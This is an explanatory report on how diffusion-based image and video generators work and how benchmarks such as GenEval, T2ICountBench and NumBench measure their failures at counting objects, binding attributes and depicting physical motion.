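# Counting, physical laws and detailed instructions: where text-to-image and text-to-video generators fail, and how the failures are measured

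## How the generators work and what the three failures look like

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A text-to-video generator produces a short clip from a prompt. Some generators are commercial services, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Images and Google's Nano Banana. Others, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, are open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and study. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

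Most of these images look convincing, but three kinds of error have persisted through many rounds of improvement. Generators draw the wrong number of objects, give a colour or position to the wrong object, or show things in a video moving in ways that physical laws rule out. A good part of the trouble comes from how the generators work.

### From noise to a picture

Most open generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. In training, a computer mixes random noise into real pictures and adjusts a neural network, called the denoiser, until it is good at working out how the noise changed them. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and has the denoiser remove it a little at a time.

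Flow matching fits into two formulas, which *NanoFLUX* (2026), a paper on shrinking a large generator to run on phones, sets out compactly. Let x₀ be a training picture, ε an array of random numbers of the same size, and t a number between 0 and 1. The noisy mixture is

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the picture is intact, at t = 1 only noise remains, and in between the mixture moves along a straight line from one to the other. Its velocity along that line is ε − x₀. The denoiser f receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt p, and training pushes its output towards that velocity by reducing the loss

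L = average of ‖f(xₜ, t, p) − (ε − x₀)‖²

over many pictures, noise arrays and values of t. Older diffusion models mix in the noise on a different schedule and usually predict the noise itself, but the rest carries over.

Generation follows the line in reverse, from noise to picture. The computer fills an array with random numbers, the starting noise, and sets t to 1. The denoiser predicts a velocity, and a procedure called the sampler moves the array a small distance in the opposite direction, towards a picture. The denoiser then runs again on the slightly cleaner array. With 40 equal steps, each step subtracts one fortieth of the predicted velocity. Yue and Vance (2026) used between 28 and 50 steps for each of the five open models they tested in *Same Layout, Different Count*.

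The generator needs many steps because a squared-error loss trains it to predict averages. At t = 1 the array holds no trace of any picture, so the best prediction points towards the average of all the training pictures that fit the prompt, which is a blur. One small step in that direction makes some pictures slightly more likely than others, and the next prediction averages over a narrower set. Broad composition therefore settles early and fine detail late, and a word in the prompt can matter much more at one stage than at another. Yue and Vance found that number words act in the first steps in the three models they timed.

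A random-number generator produces the starting noise from a whole number called the seed. With a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise during generation, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. Researchers rely heavily on this because they can keep the noise, change one word, and attribute any change in the picture to that word.

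### The latent image and the denoiser

Processing pixels directly takes a lot of computation, so the generators work on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder network turns the picture into a smaller array, the latent image. The denoiser works only on this array, and a decoder network turns the finished array back into pixels. In FLUX.1-dev, an open model from the German company Black Forest Labs, a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 128 by 128 positions with 16 numbers each, one twelfth as many numbers. Each position describes roughly a block of eight by eight pixels, so a cup 160 pixels across covers about 400 positions, and no entry in the array stands for a particular cup, such as the third one.

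Denoisers come in two main designs. The older one, the U-Net, shrinks the array in stages to a coarse grid and then expands it again, with links that carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the expanding ones. SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, uses a U-Net. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent image into small patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image use this design. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small models of both designs so that their findings would cover both older and newer generators.

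### How the words get in

A network called a text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or piece of a word. The encoder varies among the models in Yue and Vance's study. SDXL uses only CLIP, a network trained to match pictures to captions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev combine CLIP with T5, a language model. FLUX.2 [klein] uses the newer language model Qwen3, and Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images along with text and answers questions about them.

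The word vectors influence the picture through attention. Each image patch produces a query vector, and each word produces a key vector and a value vector. The denoiser compares the patch's query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the patch. A patch in the lower left may draw mostly on "cube" and a little on "blue". SDXL does this in separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process patches and words together in joint attention, so the word vectors also change as the picture forms.

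The weights are soft, which matters for the failures. If a prompt names a black sphere and a blue cube, nothing forces the patches that draw on "cube" to draw on "blue" as well. The text encoder helps by blending neighbouring words into each other's vectors, but the network still has to learn which colour belongs to which object, and it may learn this imperfectly.

Guidance strength sets how hard the prompt pulls. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

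v = v(empty) + w·(v(prompt) − v(empty))

With w = 1 the sampler uses the prediction made with the prompt. With w = 5 it goes five times as far along the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt. Some models, including FLUX.1-dev, are trained to imitate the result in a single run per step. Higher values usually give pictures closer to the prompt, but with less variety and, eventually, garish colours. Guidance amplifies the prompt as a whole, so in its ordinary form it cannot strengthen only the number of objects requested.

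### Video

For video, the array also has a time axis. The encoder compresses a clip in time as well as in space, the starting noise covers the whole clip, and the denoiser removes noise from all the frames together, using attention across time. This is how a ball keeps the same colour from the first frame to the last. Systems for longer clips often generate them in segments, feeding the end of each into the next.

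In image-to-video generation, the user supplies the first frame along with the text. The denoiser receives that frame as an additional input and generates the rest of the clip to fit it. Because the frame already shows the objects, their colours and their number, the generator mostly has to produce the motion. This makes the method useful for testing motion by itself.

A physics simulation stores the position and speed of each body, applies the forces, and computes each moment from the one before. A denoiser that cleans all the frames together instead forms the beginning, middle and end of a fall at the same time, and no step derives one from another.

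### What the process leaves out

Nothing in this procedure counts objects, checks that a colour is on the right object, or computes a trajectory, and the training loss has no term for any of these. For example, a training picture may have the caption "eight apples on a table" while the denoiser's prediction amounts to the same picture with seven. If the missing apple covers two per cent of the image, the error is in two per cent of the array, and it adds as much to the loss as an error of the same size in a fold of the tablecloth. A swapped colour, or a ball slightly too high in one frame, carries no special penalty either.

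A generator may still learn to count, because neural networks can learn operations that nobody wrote into them, and captions containing the word "three" do tend to come with pictures of three things. But whatever a denoiser learns about number, colour and gravity, it learns indirectly, because doing so made its predictions somewhat more accurate on average. How much it learns this way has to be tested by experiment.

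### Rewritten prompts and undisclosed designs

Prompt rewriting is a widespread remedy that does not change the denoiser. A language model expands or rephrases the prompt before the image is generated. "Six eggs in a carton" might become "an open cardboard carton holding two rows of three white eggs, seen from above". The longer prompt specifies the arrangement and resembles the detailed captions used to train recent generators. Rewriting helps only as far as the denoiser follows the new text, and it can add details the user did not want.

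Commercial systems of 2026 also reason about the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tool use, including live web search, to image generation. Google's developer guide, *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana 🍌)*, describes a similar "Thinking" process in Nano Banana Pro that runs by default and refines the composition before generation. Because Google's interface returns only a summary of the reasoning and hides the full trace, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) could record only that summary in *Banana100*, a study of repeated image editing.

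Companies often don't disclose how these systems generate images. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method (which builds a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones), or a hybrid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the next release, describes the training data in general terms and omits the architecture. For Nano Banana 2, the architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* names Gemini 3 Flash as the basis and refers readers to that model's own card. Explanations based on starting noise and denoising steps therefore apply to the open models, where researchers can check them. For these products they are at most guesses, although the products' errors can still be counted without knowing how they work.

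### The three failures

A wrong count is the easiest of the three failures to recognise. Yue and Vance give the example of a prompt for twenty cream pitchers, which will rarely produce twenty. Tang and colleagues had Nano Banana Pro repeatedly add one apple to a table, using each output as the next input. At seven apples, the model correctly stated the current number and the new total of eight in its reasoning summary, but the picture it returned had no new apple. In one run this happened three consecutive times, and at the next step the model added a whole row of apples.

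Attribute binding means giving each colour, material or other property to the object the prompt assigns it to. Jeong and colleagues use prompts such as "black sphere and blue cube". If a generator returns a blue sphere and a black cube, both shapes and both colours are present, so a checker that looked only for those four words would pass the picture. Generators make the same kind of mistake with positions, such as putting a red ball to the right of a brown one when the prompt puts it on the left.

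An example of impossible motion would be a generated clip in which a steel ball falls from a table at constant speed. A real ball starts from rest and speeds up, covering distances in the proportion 1 : 3 : 5 over successive equal intervals. It drops about 20 centimetres in the first fifth of a second and about 59 in the next. Any single frame of the clip would pass for a photograph. The clip breaks the law of falling bodies, but this shows only when frames are compared, so a viewer can miss it and a test that examines frames one by one will miss it.

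### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing generators. It consists of a set of prompts, the outputs each generator makes from them, a judge, and a score.

Yue and Vance's counting test uses prompts of the form "a photo of" a number and an object, with the number in words and the object one of 64 everyday types. They chose the types from the category names in LVIS, a collection of labelled photographs, without looking at any generated images, so that they could not favour objects that came out well. They fixed the seeds, and all prompts for a given object shared the same starting noise. People who did not know the number in the prompt counted the objects by clicking on each one. Two people counted each image separately, and a third decided where they differed. Three object detectors, networks that find and draw boxes around objects of a named category, also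 counted the objects in each image.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most large benchmarks rely on an automatic judge, either an object detector or a vision-language model. GenEval, a widely used 2023 benchmark for counts, colours and positions, uses a detector. The judge's mistakes carry over into the score. Video is harder to judge because the judge has to follow an object from frame to frame. It may rate how plausible the motion looks, or measure the object's path and compare it with the path a physical law predicts.

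The scores differ in whether they give partial credit. Exact-match accuracy is the share of images that contain exactly the number of objects the prompt requests. If the prompt asks for twenty pitchers, an image with nineteen counts as a miss, just as an image with three does. For prompts with several parts, testers split the text into atoms, each of which is one checkable object, attribute, count or relation. "Three red cups to the left of a blue plate" has six atoms: cups, plate, red, blue, three, and "to the left of". An otherwise correct image with four cups scores five out of six at the atom level, but zero at the prompt level, where every atom has to be correct.

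## How often generators draw the wrong number of objects

How often a generator draws the wrong number of objects depends mostly on how many the prompt asks for. When prompts asked for two to six ordinary objects, people judged the best open model they checked to be correct about nine times in ten. Errors increase quickly between five and ten objects, and correct pictures of twenty are rare. Published rates are otherwise hard to compare because benchmarks score images so differently. One passes a prompt if any of four images is correct. The largest gives partial credit, so a picture with the wrong number of objects can still score well.

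### Up to ten objects

For GeckoNum, a 2024 benchmark that predates the current models, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues ran 1,386 prompts through twelve models and had five people annotate each image without seeing the prompt (*Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*). The best model, OpenAI's DALL·E 3, drew the exact number in 45.2 per cent of cases, and SDXL did so in 22.8 per cent. On the simplest prompts, DALL·E 3's accuracy fell from 94 per cent for one object to 76 for two, 67 for three and 44 for four. With numbers no higher than four, its accuracy fell from 76 per cent to 48 when the prompt named a second kind of object with its own number. Ten of the twelve models did better when the prompt spelled the number out ("three") than when it used a digit ("3"). The two image benchmarks described below, T2ICountBench and NumBench, use digits, which may make them slightly harder.

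Later models are much better at drawing small numbers of objects. GenEval's counting prompts ask for two, three or four of one object. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) collects the scores: 39 per cent for SDXL, 79 for FLUX.1-dev, 85 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 89 for Qwen-Image, or 93 with Qwen-Image's own prompt rewriting. These scores are probably too low for the recent models. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GenEval's automatic judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, 75.4 per cent across all categories, while human judges gave it 93.1.

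For *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one author judged 1,140 images from each of three open models. The prompts were slightly harder, asking for two to four phones, chairs or traffic lights, or for a single object with a set number of parts, such as a dresser with six drawers. Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image, succeeded in 92.0 per cent of the images, Z-Image in 71.3 per cent and FLUX.2 [dev] in 66.6 per cent. Traffic lights lowered the FLUX.2 [dev] figure. The model often puts several signal heads on one pole, and the annotator rejected about five in six of its traffic-light pictures as impossible to count fairly. On the other six objects its success rate works out at between 76 and 79 per cent, which narrows the gap to Qwen-Image-2512 but does not close it.

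The prompts discussed so far ask for little besides the number. Kamath and colleagues also wrote a harder set, with prompts of up to ten parts and counts from two to seven, for example "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". On those prompts, counting was again among the weakest skills of the four strongest models, along with spatial relations and verbs.

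The same models do much worse when a prompt asks for more than five objects. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) introduces T2ICountBench, which covers every number of objects from 1 to 15. Its 525 prompts vary the object, setting and style, as in "13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style". The fifteen systems tested include Google's Imagen 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, DALL·E 3, FLUX 1.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Accuracy was roughly 60 to 80 per cent for one to five objects and 10 to 30 per cent for six to ten. Over the whole range, Imagen 3 had the highest accuracy, at 43 per cent, and Recraft V3 the lowest, at 25 per cent.

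Those rates are higher than a user who makes a single image should expect. Each system made four images per prompt, and five graduate students passed the prompt if at least one of the four had the right number of objects. A system that passes 20 per cent of prompts under this rule could have the right number in anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent of its individual images. The students also disagreed fairly often, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

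Few measurements of 2026 models cover counts from five to ten. The best figures by individual number come from Yue and Vance, who made one FLUX.2 [klein] image per number for each of their 64 object types. SAM 3, one of their automatic counters, found exactly the requested number in 66 per cent of the images at two objects, 52 per cent at four, 20 per cent at six and 9 per cent at eight. Part of the drop may come from the counter, which misses many objects in crowded pictures, but people found a similar pattern in the 2025 systems.

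### Video

Video generators of early 2025 did worse, even with fewer objects. In *Can You Count to Nine?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them, including Sora, Kling, Pika 2.2 and the open model Wan2.1, with 165 prompts asking for 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 people, natural things or artefacts. They used the shortest clips available, typically four seconds, to isolate counting as far as possible. Five students watched every clip.

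Averaged over the ten generators, accuracy was 91 per cent for one object, 46 for three, 27 for five, 17 for seven and 7 for nine. Pika 2.2 had the highest overall accuracy, 50 per cent, though the single-object prompts raised that figure considerably. For nine objects, Hailuo did best with 18 per cent, and three generators got none right. Each generator's rate for a given number of objects is based on 33 prompts, so one clip changes it by three points. The marking was lenient here too, because when the students reported different numbers, a clip passed if any one of them had the right count.

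The students also rated what share of the objects looked genuine and recognisable, and this share barely changed with the number requested. Mochi-1 never drew the right number when asked for nine objects, yet 93 per cent of the objects it drew for those prompts looked convincing. A casual viewer therefore cannot tell from how the objects look that a clip contains the wrong number of them.

### More than ten objects

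In T2ICountBench, each system had four attempts at each prompt. For prompts with 11 to 15 objects, every system except Imagen 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Tencent's Hunyuan had an accuracy below 10 per cent. Recraft V3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 2 per cent.

Newer open models do slightly better. Yue and Vance had people count the objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s images for 16 of the object types, at requested counts of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30. Ten of the 80 images (13 per cent) had the right number, against 4 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same prompts. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 3 to 15 percentage points. People's median count for the FLUX.2 [klein] images was 19 when 20 objects were requested, 20 when 25 were requested, and 9 when 30 were requested.

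Automatic counters found far fewer objects than people did in the same model's images. SAM 3 found none of the requested objects in 39 per cent of the images meant to show 12 to 30 objects. When 20 to 30 objects were requested, the detectors' median counts were between 1 and 6, while people counted 9 to 20. This gap matters for NumBench, which takes its scores from detectors.

### NumBench: one to a hundred objects

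*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest counting test, with 640,000 prompts covering 1,600 categories of object and every number from 1 to 100. Earlier counting benchmarks went no higher than 25. *NumBench* is so large because it crosses several factors, so that each can be studied while the others stay balanced.

The set starts from 160,000 core prompts. Half name one category and a number, and the other half name two categories, each with its own number. Every whole number from 1 to 100 appears equally often, and so does every category. Each core prompt has two layout versions, one that leaves the arrangement open and one that adds a grid, a scene or a random scatter. Each version has a clean form and a modified form that adds two or three words such as "blurry", "overlapping", "merged" or "cropped", which brings the total to 640,000 prompts.

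Half of the prompts contain modifiers such as "merged", which is odd for a counting test, because a generator that follows that word will draw objects nobody can count. Wadhwa and colleagues present the set as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that people write such prompts. Ordinary requests would probably get better results than the averages show.

#### The score

NumBench does not report exact-match accuracy. Its measure is the Confidence-Weighted Numeric Precision Score, or cw-NPS, which combines three detectors: OW-DETR, Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT. Each detector attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every box it draws. A calibration step, fitted on 5,000 separate images, corrects each detector's tendency to be too sure or too unsure. The score then drops boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, adds up the confidences of those that remain, and averages the three sums. For category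 i with requested count nᵢ, this soft count is

n̂ᵢ = (1/3) · Σ over detectors · Σ over boxes of c · [c ≥ T(nᵢ)]

where c is the calibrated confidence of a box and the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold T is 0.7 for requests up to three, falls in a straight line to 0.3 at ten, and stays there, because detectors are less sure of themselves when objects are small and crowded. With k categories in the prompt,

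cw-NPS = max(0, 1 − (1/k) · Σ |n̂ᵢ − nᵢ| / nᵢ)

The score is one minus the average relative error of the soft count, with a minimum of zero. It is based on each category's error separately, so it catches some errors that a total would hide. If a prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the picture has five cats and no dogs, the total is right, but the relative error is two thirds for cats and one for dogs, so the score is one sixth.

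The soft count can give a picture with the wrong number of objects a higher score than a correct one. Suppose a prompt asks for ten apples and all three detectors box every apple with confidence 0.9. A picture with ten apples has a soft count of 9 and scores 0.90, while a picture with eleven has a soft count of 9.9 and scores 0.99. So cw-NPS shows whether the number of objects is roughly right, but it is a poor test of whether it is exact. As a check, Wadhwa and colleagues also computed a simpler score, b-NPS, which counts every box with confidence above 0.5 as one object. It runs somewhat higher but falls in the same way.

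#### The results

Wadhwa and colleagues ran two open models, SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev], on the full set. They also ran two research methods on it: CountGen, designed to produce exact numbers of objects, and Bounded Attention, which keeps the subjects of a prompt apart. They generated four images per prompt, 10.24 million in total. The table gives cw-NPS for prompts with one category.

| Requested count | SDXL | FLUX.2 [dev] | Bounded Attention | CountGen |
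|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.553 | 0.560 | 0.623 | 0.692 |
| 26–50 | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.442 | 0.485 |
| 51–75 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.284 | 0.311 |
| 76–100 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.129 |

CountGen's score falls 81 per cent from the first range to the last, and FLUX.2 [dev]'s falls 86 per cent. A score of 0.081 means the soft count differs from the requested number by at least 92 per cent on average. When the prompt names two categories, Bounded Attention overtakes CountGen in every range (0.641 to 0.610 in the lowest), which fits its purpose of keeping subjects apart.

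Five commercial services, two from OpenAI (including Sora) and one each from Google, Midjourney and xAI, were tested on a balanced subset of 3,200 prompts. The best scored below 0.75 on prompts for 1 to 25 objects, and all scored 0.16 or lower on prompts for 76 to 100.

SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] score nearly the same in every range, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence: SDXL's GenEval counting score is half that of FLUX.1-dev, the older relative of FLUX.2 [dev]. The difference may not show in the lowest range, 1 to 25, because only two in five of its requests are for ten objects or fewer, the counts on which newer models have improved most. Partial credit and the modified prompts may also obscure the difference.

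To rank the factors, the study compared the best and worst levels of each factor while holding the others fixed, and divided the gap by the best score. Averaged over all nine systems, the gap was 0.81 for the count range, 0.57 for layout, 0.51 for one category versus two, and 0.45 for clean versus modified appearance. The requested number almost certainly has the largest effect. The order of the other factors is less certain, because layout has four levels while the last two factors have two each, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more levels.

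Among the guided layouts, prompts asking for a grid averaged 0.45, against 0.32 for a random scatter and 0.31 for a scene. This agrees with the study's model of counting errors, in which objects that land on the same spot merge into one. But grid prompts may also produce larger objects and plainer backgrounds, which make objects easier to detect, and Wadhwa and colleagues say their comparison cannot separate these explanations. They also give no matching average for prompts that don't specify a layout, so it is unclear how much asking for a grid helps.

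#### How far to trust the scores

Three people independently counted the objects in 14,400 of the images. They agreed well when the prompt requested 1 to 25 objects (Fleiss' kappa of 0.82), but less well for 26 to 50 (0.58) and 76 to 100 (0.33). The detectors' counts correlated with the human counts at above 0.80 in the two lower ranges and at about 0.40 in the highest. The study gives no separate figures for 51 to 75 and recommends treating all requests above 50 as a stress test.

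That advice seems right, and it changes how to read the bottom half of the table. When three people can't agree on how many raccoons are in a crowded picture, there is no exact number for a detector to recover. The drop to near zero shows that the generators no longer produce a crowd of distinct, countable things, but not how far short of the requested number they fall. Yue and Vance's counts suggest that detectors exaggerate the shortfall.

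Using any one of the three detectors instead of all three shifts the overall score by at least 0.10. CountGen's lead over FLUX.2 [dev] in the lowest range is only slightly larger, at 0.132. The gap between SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] is 0.007, which is far too small to rank one above the other.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tried 243 ordinary-language prompts, most of which came from earlier benchmarks, all for fewer than ten objects. The methods ranked in broadly the same order, and no system scored above 0.67. One prompt is for three ginger kittens and two grey ones, and some of the pictures show five kittens with the colours split wrongly. Counting scores for fewer than ten objects therefore partly reflect errors in assigning colours.

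### The newest commercial systems

NumBench collected its commercial images between January 2025 and July 2026. The OpenAI images are the oldest, from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3. OpenAI has replaced its image model several times since. Its developer page for one successor, *GPT-Image-2*, lists a version dated 21 April 2026. ChatGPT Images 2.5 followed in September, after NumBench had stopped collecting. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison noted better instruction-following over several turns but did not mention counting.

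There seems to be no published test that gives accuracy by requested number for GPT-Image-2 or its successors, or for Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. These models probably do at least as well as their predecessors on small numbers, since GPT-Image-1 scored 85 per cent on two to four objects and people gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image high marks. There is no solid evidence for ten, twenty or fifty objects. The models' reasoning step might well help with twenty, for example if it produces a written plan of four rows of five. NumBench's commercial scores don't show how well the current models count, at least for OpenAI, because it tested a model that has been out of date for well over a year.

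The little direct evidence is a reason for caution. In the study by Tang and colleagues, for example, Nano Banana Pro counted apples correctly and then failed to add them. *ABACUS* (Mondal, Nag and Dutta, 2026) describes the same problem in open models that both read and generate images. Such a model can correctly count four apples in a photograph and still fail to draw exactly four.

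## Why a large number in the prompt does not set the number of objects

Exact-match accuracy does not show why a generator misses a large number. If a generator asked for twenty pitchers draws nineteen, then twenty-three, then seventeen, the word "twenty" probably still sets the approximate count. If it draws six for every large number, the word may have no effect on the count. Training could perhaps strengthen the word's effect in the first case, but the second case needs another way to set the count.

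Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* that the starting noise influences the number of objects more than the prompt does. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on synthetic images of counted objects, then combined each of 100 starting noises with 3,000 counting prompts. Each noise tended to produce a particular number of objects. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, half of the images clustered around a few counts that depended on the noise. Objects also kept appearing in the same places.

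Yue and Vance asked whether this holds for generators as released, without the extra training. They concluded that the noise sets the layout of a large crowd, but neither the layout nor the number word sets how many objects the crowd contains.

### The same-noise test

Yue and Vance compare pictures that share an object and a starting noise and differ only in the number word. If the word still steers the count, a larger number should give more objects. For two requested counts c < c′, and with n(c) the number of objects drawn when the prompt asks for c, they define

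order = Pr[ n(c′) > n(c) | n(c′) ≠ n(c) ]

The order is the share of pairs, leaving out ties, in which the prompt asking for more objects produces more. An order of 1 means that the larger request always produces more objects, 0.5 means that it is equally likely to produce more or fewer, and anything below 0.5 means that it tends to produce fewer.

Suppose that a generator, starting from the same noise each time, draws 9 cribs when asked for 12, 11 when asked for 16, 9 when asked for 20 and 14 when asked for 25. Of the six pairs of pictures, one is a tie and is left out. In four of the other five, the larger request gives more cribs, so the order score is 0.8, even though none of the pictures has the right number. Because the pictures share the same starting noise, the score is not affected by anything the noise does to all of them, such as making every crib large.

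To judge whether an order of, say, 0.7 is good, Yue and Vance simulated a loose estimator, an imaginary generator that follows the number only roughly. Its count is

n = c · e^(s·z), rounded to a whole number

where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and s sets the scatter. They used values of s from 0.30 to 0.45. At 0.45, about two thirds of its pictures for a request of twenty would have between 13 and 31 objects. The loose estimator is exactly right in only 5 to 7 per cent of pictures with requests from 12 to 30, but it has an order of 0.72 to 0.80 for requests from 12 to 25. Those figures allow for the mistakes people make in counting crowds, which Yue and Vance modelled from 5,360 individual counts, so the comparison with real generators is fair.

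Each real generator's effective scatter is the value of s at which the loose estimator would do equally well on the order measure. If this is at most 0.45, the requests in question fall within the generator's reach, which is the range of numbers it follows. The table uses people's counts for 16 types of object, with one starting noise for each type. Brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Model | Order, requests 2–8 | Order, requests 12–25 | Effective scatter, 12–25 | Exactly right, 12–30 |
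|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 [0.30, 0.64] | above 3 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 [0.43, 0.69] | 1.55 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 [0.53, 0.78] | 0.69 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 [0.62, 0.84] | 0.42 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 [0.65, 0.90] | 0.33 | 21% |
| Loose estimator (s = 0.45 / 0.30) | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.30 | 5–7% |

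All five models follow small numbers, but their results differ above ten. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws a median of 4.5 to 8.5 objects whatever large number the prompt contains. FLUX.1-dev's median even falls, from 8 objects when the prompt asks for sixteen to 1.5 when it asks for thirty. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image follow the number up to twenty-five about as well as the loose estimator does. Qwen-Image draws exactly the right number in 63 per cent of its pictures at twelve, 25 per cent at sixteen and none at thirty. Some of its success comes from its tendency to arrange objects in rows and columns. Ten of its 17 correct pictures of 12 to 30 objects are complete grids.

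With only 16 types of object, the intervals are wide and the ranking of the five models in the table is uncertain. When Yue and Vance compared models on the same objects, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image did better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, but SDXL could belong with either pair. SDXL's order rises to 0.78 on a different set of objects, chosen because a detector finds them easily, so the reach depends on the object as well as the model.

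FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image all do clearly worse on pairs that include thirty, and the order score for FLUX.2 [klein] on those pairs falls to 0.44. The word itself may be part of the cause. According to two of three automatic counters, FLUX.2 [klein] draws fewer objects for "thirty" than its results for "twenty-seven" and "thirty-five" would suggest, though the third counter shows no dip.

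### Why the usual scores cannot tell following from ignoring

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the loose estimator would get nearly the same exact-match score, although only the estimator follows the requested number. Checking whether the requested number comes up more often than its neighbours does little to tell them apart either. Between twenty and thirty, the loose estimator draws the requested number only one to three percentage points more often than it draws another number from that range, a difference too small to detect with 16 types of object.

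Partial credit can be worse, because it can favor a constant guess over an estimator that responds to the prompt. A generator that always draws sixteen objects has relative errors of 0.33, 0, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.47 on requests for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30, an average of 0.27. The loose estimator's average error is 0.38 at the wider scatter, which is worse than the constant guess, and 0.25 at the narrower one, which is slightly better. NumBench's cw-NPS is one minus the relative error, so if its detectors found every object with full confidence, the constant generator would score 0.73 on these five requests. It would get no credit on the same-noise test, because its counts would never differ.

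The order measure still needs a reliable count. Grounding DINO, one of the detectors Yue and Vance used, finds fewer objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s pictures when the prompt asks for twenty-five than when it asks for twelve. When people count the objects, the median rises from 12 to 20. If a detector misses more objects as pictures get more crowded, a generator that draws more objects when asked for more can appear to draw fewer.

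### The layout stays and the count changes

Yue and Vance then examined Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium more closely, because the number word seems to have less effect above ten in it than in any other model except FLUX.1-dev. From the same starting point, they made one change at a time: they used a new number, used a new seed, wrote the same number in digits, replaced "a photo of" with "a photograph of", or redrew only the fine part of the starting noise.

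The redraw works as follows. A Fourier transform splits an array into waves, from broad ones that repeat once or twice across the picture to fine ones that repeat dozens of times. The redraw keeps the broad waves of one noise and takes the fine waves from another:

z = F⁻¹( [r ≤ f]·F₁ + [r > f]·F₂ )

F₁ and F₂ are the transforms of the two noises, r is the number of times a wave repeats across the picture, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an array. The square brackets again equal 1 or 0. With f = 8, the new noise matches the old one only in structure larger than about an eighth of the picture. Most waves are shorter than that, so this replaces 98 per cent of the noise's variance.

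They measured how much of the layout stayed the same by shrinking both pictures to a 24 by 24 grid of grey squares and computing the correlation between them. They measured how much the count changed by taking the average absolute change in log(1 + n), where n is the number of objects. A change of 0.5 is roughly the difference between ten objects and seventeen, or between ten and six. The figures below come from SAM 3's counts for 64 types of object.

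| Change, from the same starting noise | Layout kept, large requests | Change in count, requests 2, 4, 8 | Change in count, requests 12, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| New seed | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Same number in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photograph" for "photo" | not given | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Fine noise redrawn (f = 8) | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When the requested number is small, changing it moves the count about twice as far as changing the seed, and in the right direction. Above ten, replacing "twelve" with "thirty" moves the count about as far as writing "12" for "twelve", and in no consistent direction. Across nine requested numbers from 12 to 30 and two seeds, the larger request gave more objects in 50 per cent of the pairs whose counts differed, and the data rule out a share above 54 per cent. The kind of object explains about 66 per cent of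 the variation in these counts, and the requested number about 0.2 per cent.

The redraw shows that the layout does not determine the count. It preserves the composition as well as changing the number in the prompt does, yet it shifts the count of a large crowd about two thirds as much. People's counts of 16 types give a similar ratio, 0.69, though the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.20. Counting error does not explain the effect, since the redraw changed people's counts by 0.30 on average, while two separate counts of the same picture differed by 0.12.

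These results qualify those of Zhao and colleagues. In both studies, images generated from the same noise have objects in much the same places. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained on counted crowds also tends to produce the same number of objects from the same noise, but the released Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does not. The findings are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues also report that their training made the model depend more on the noise.

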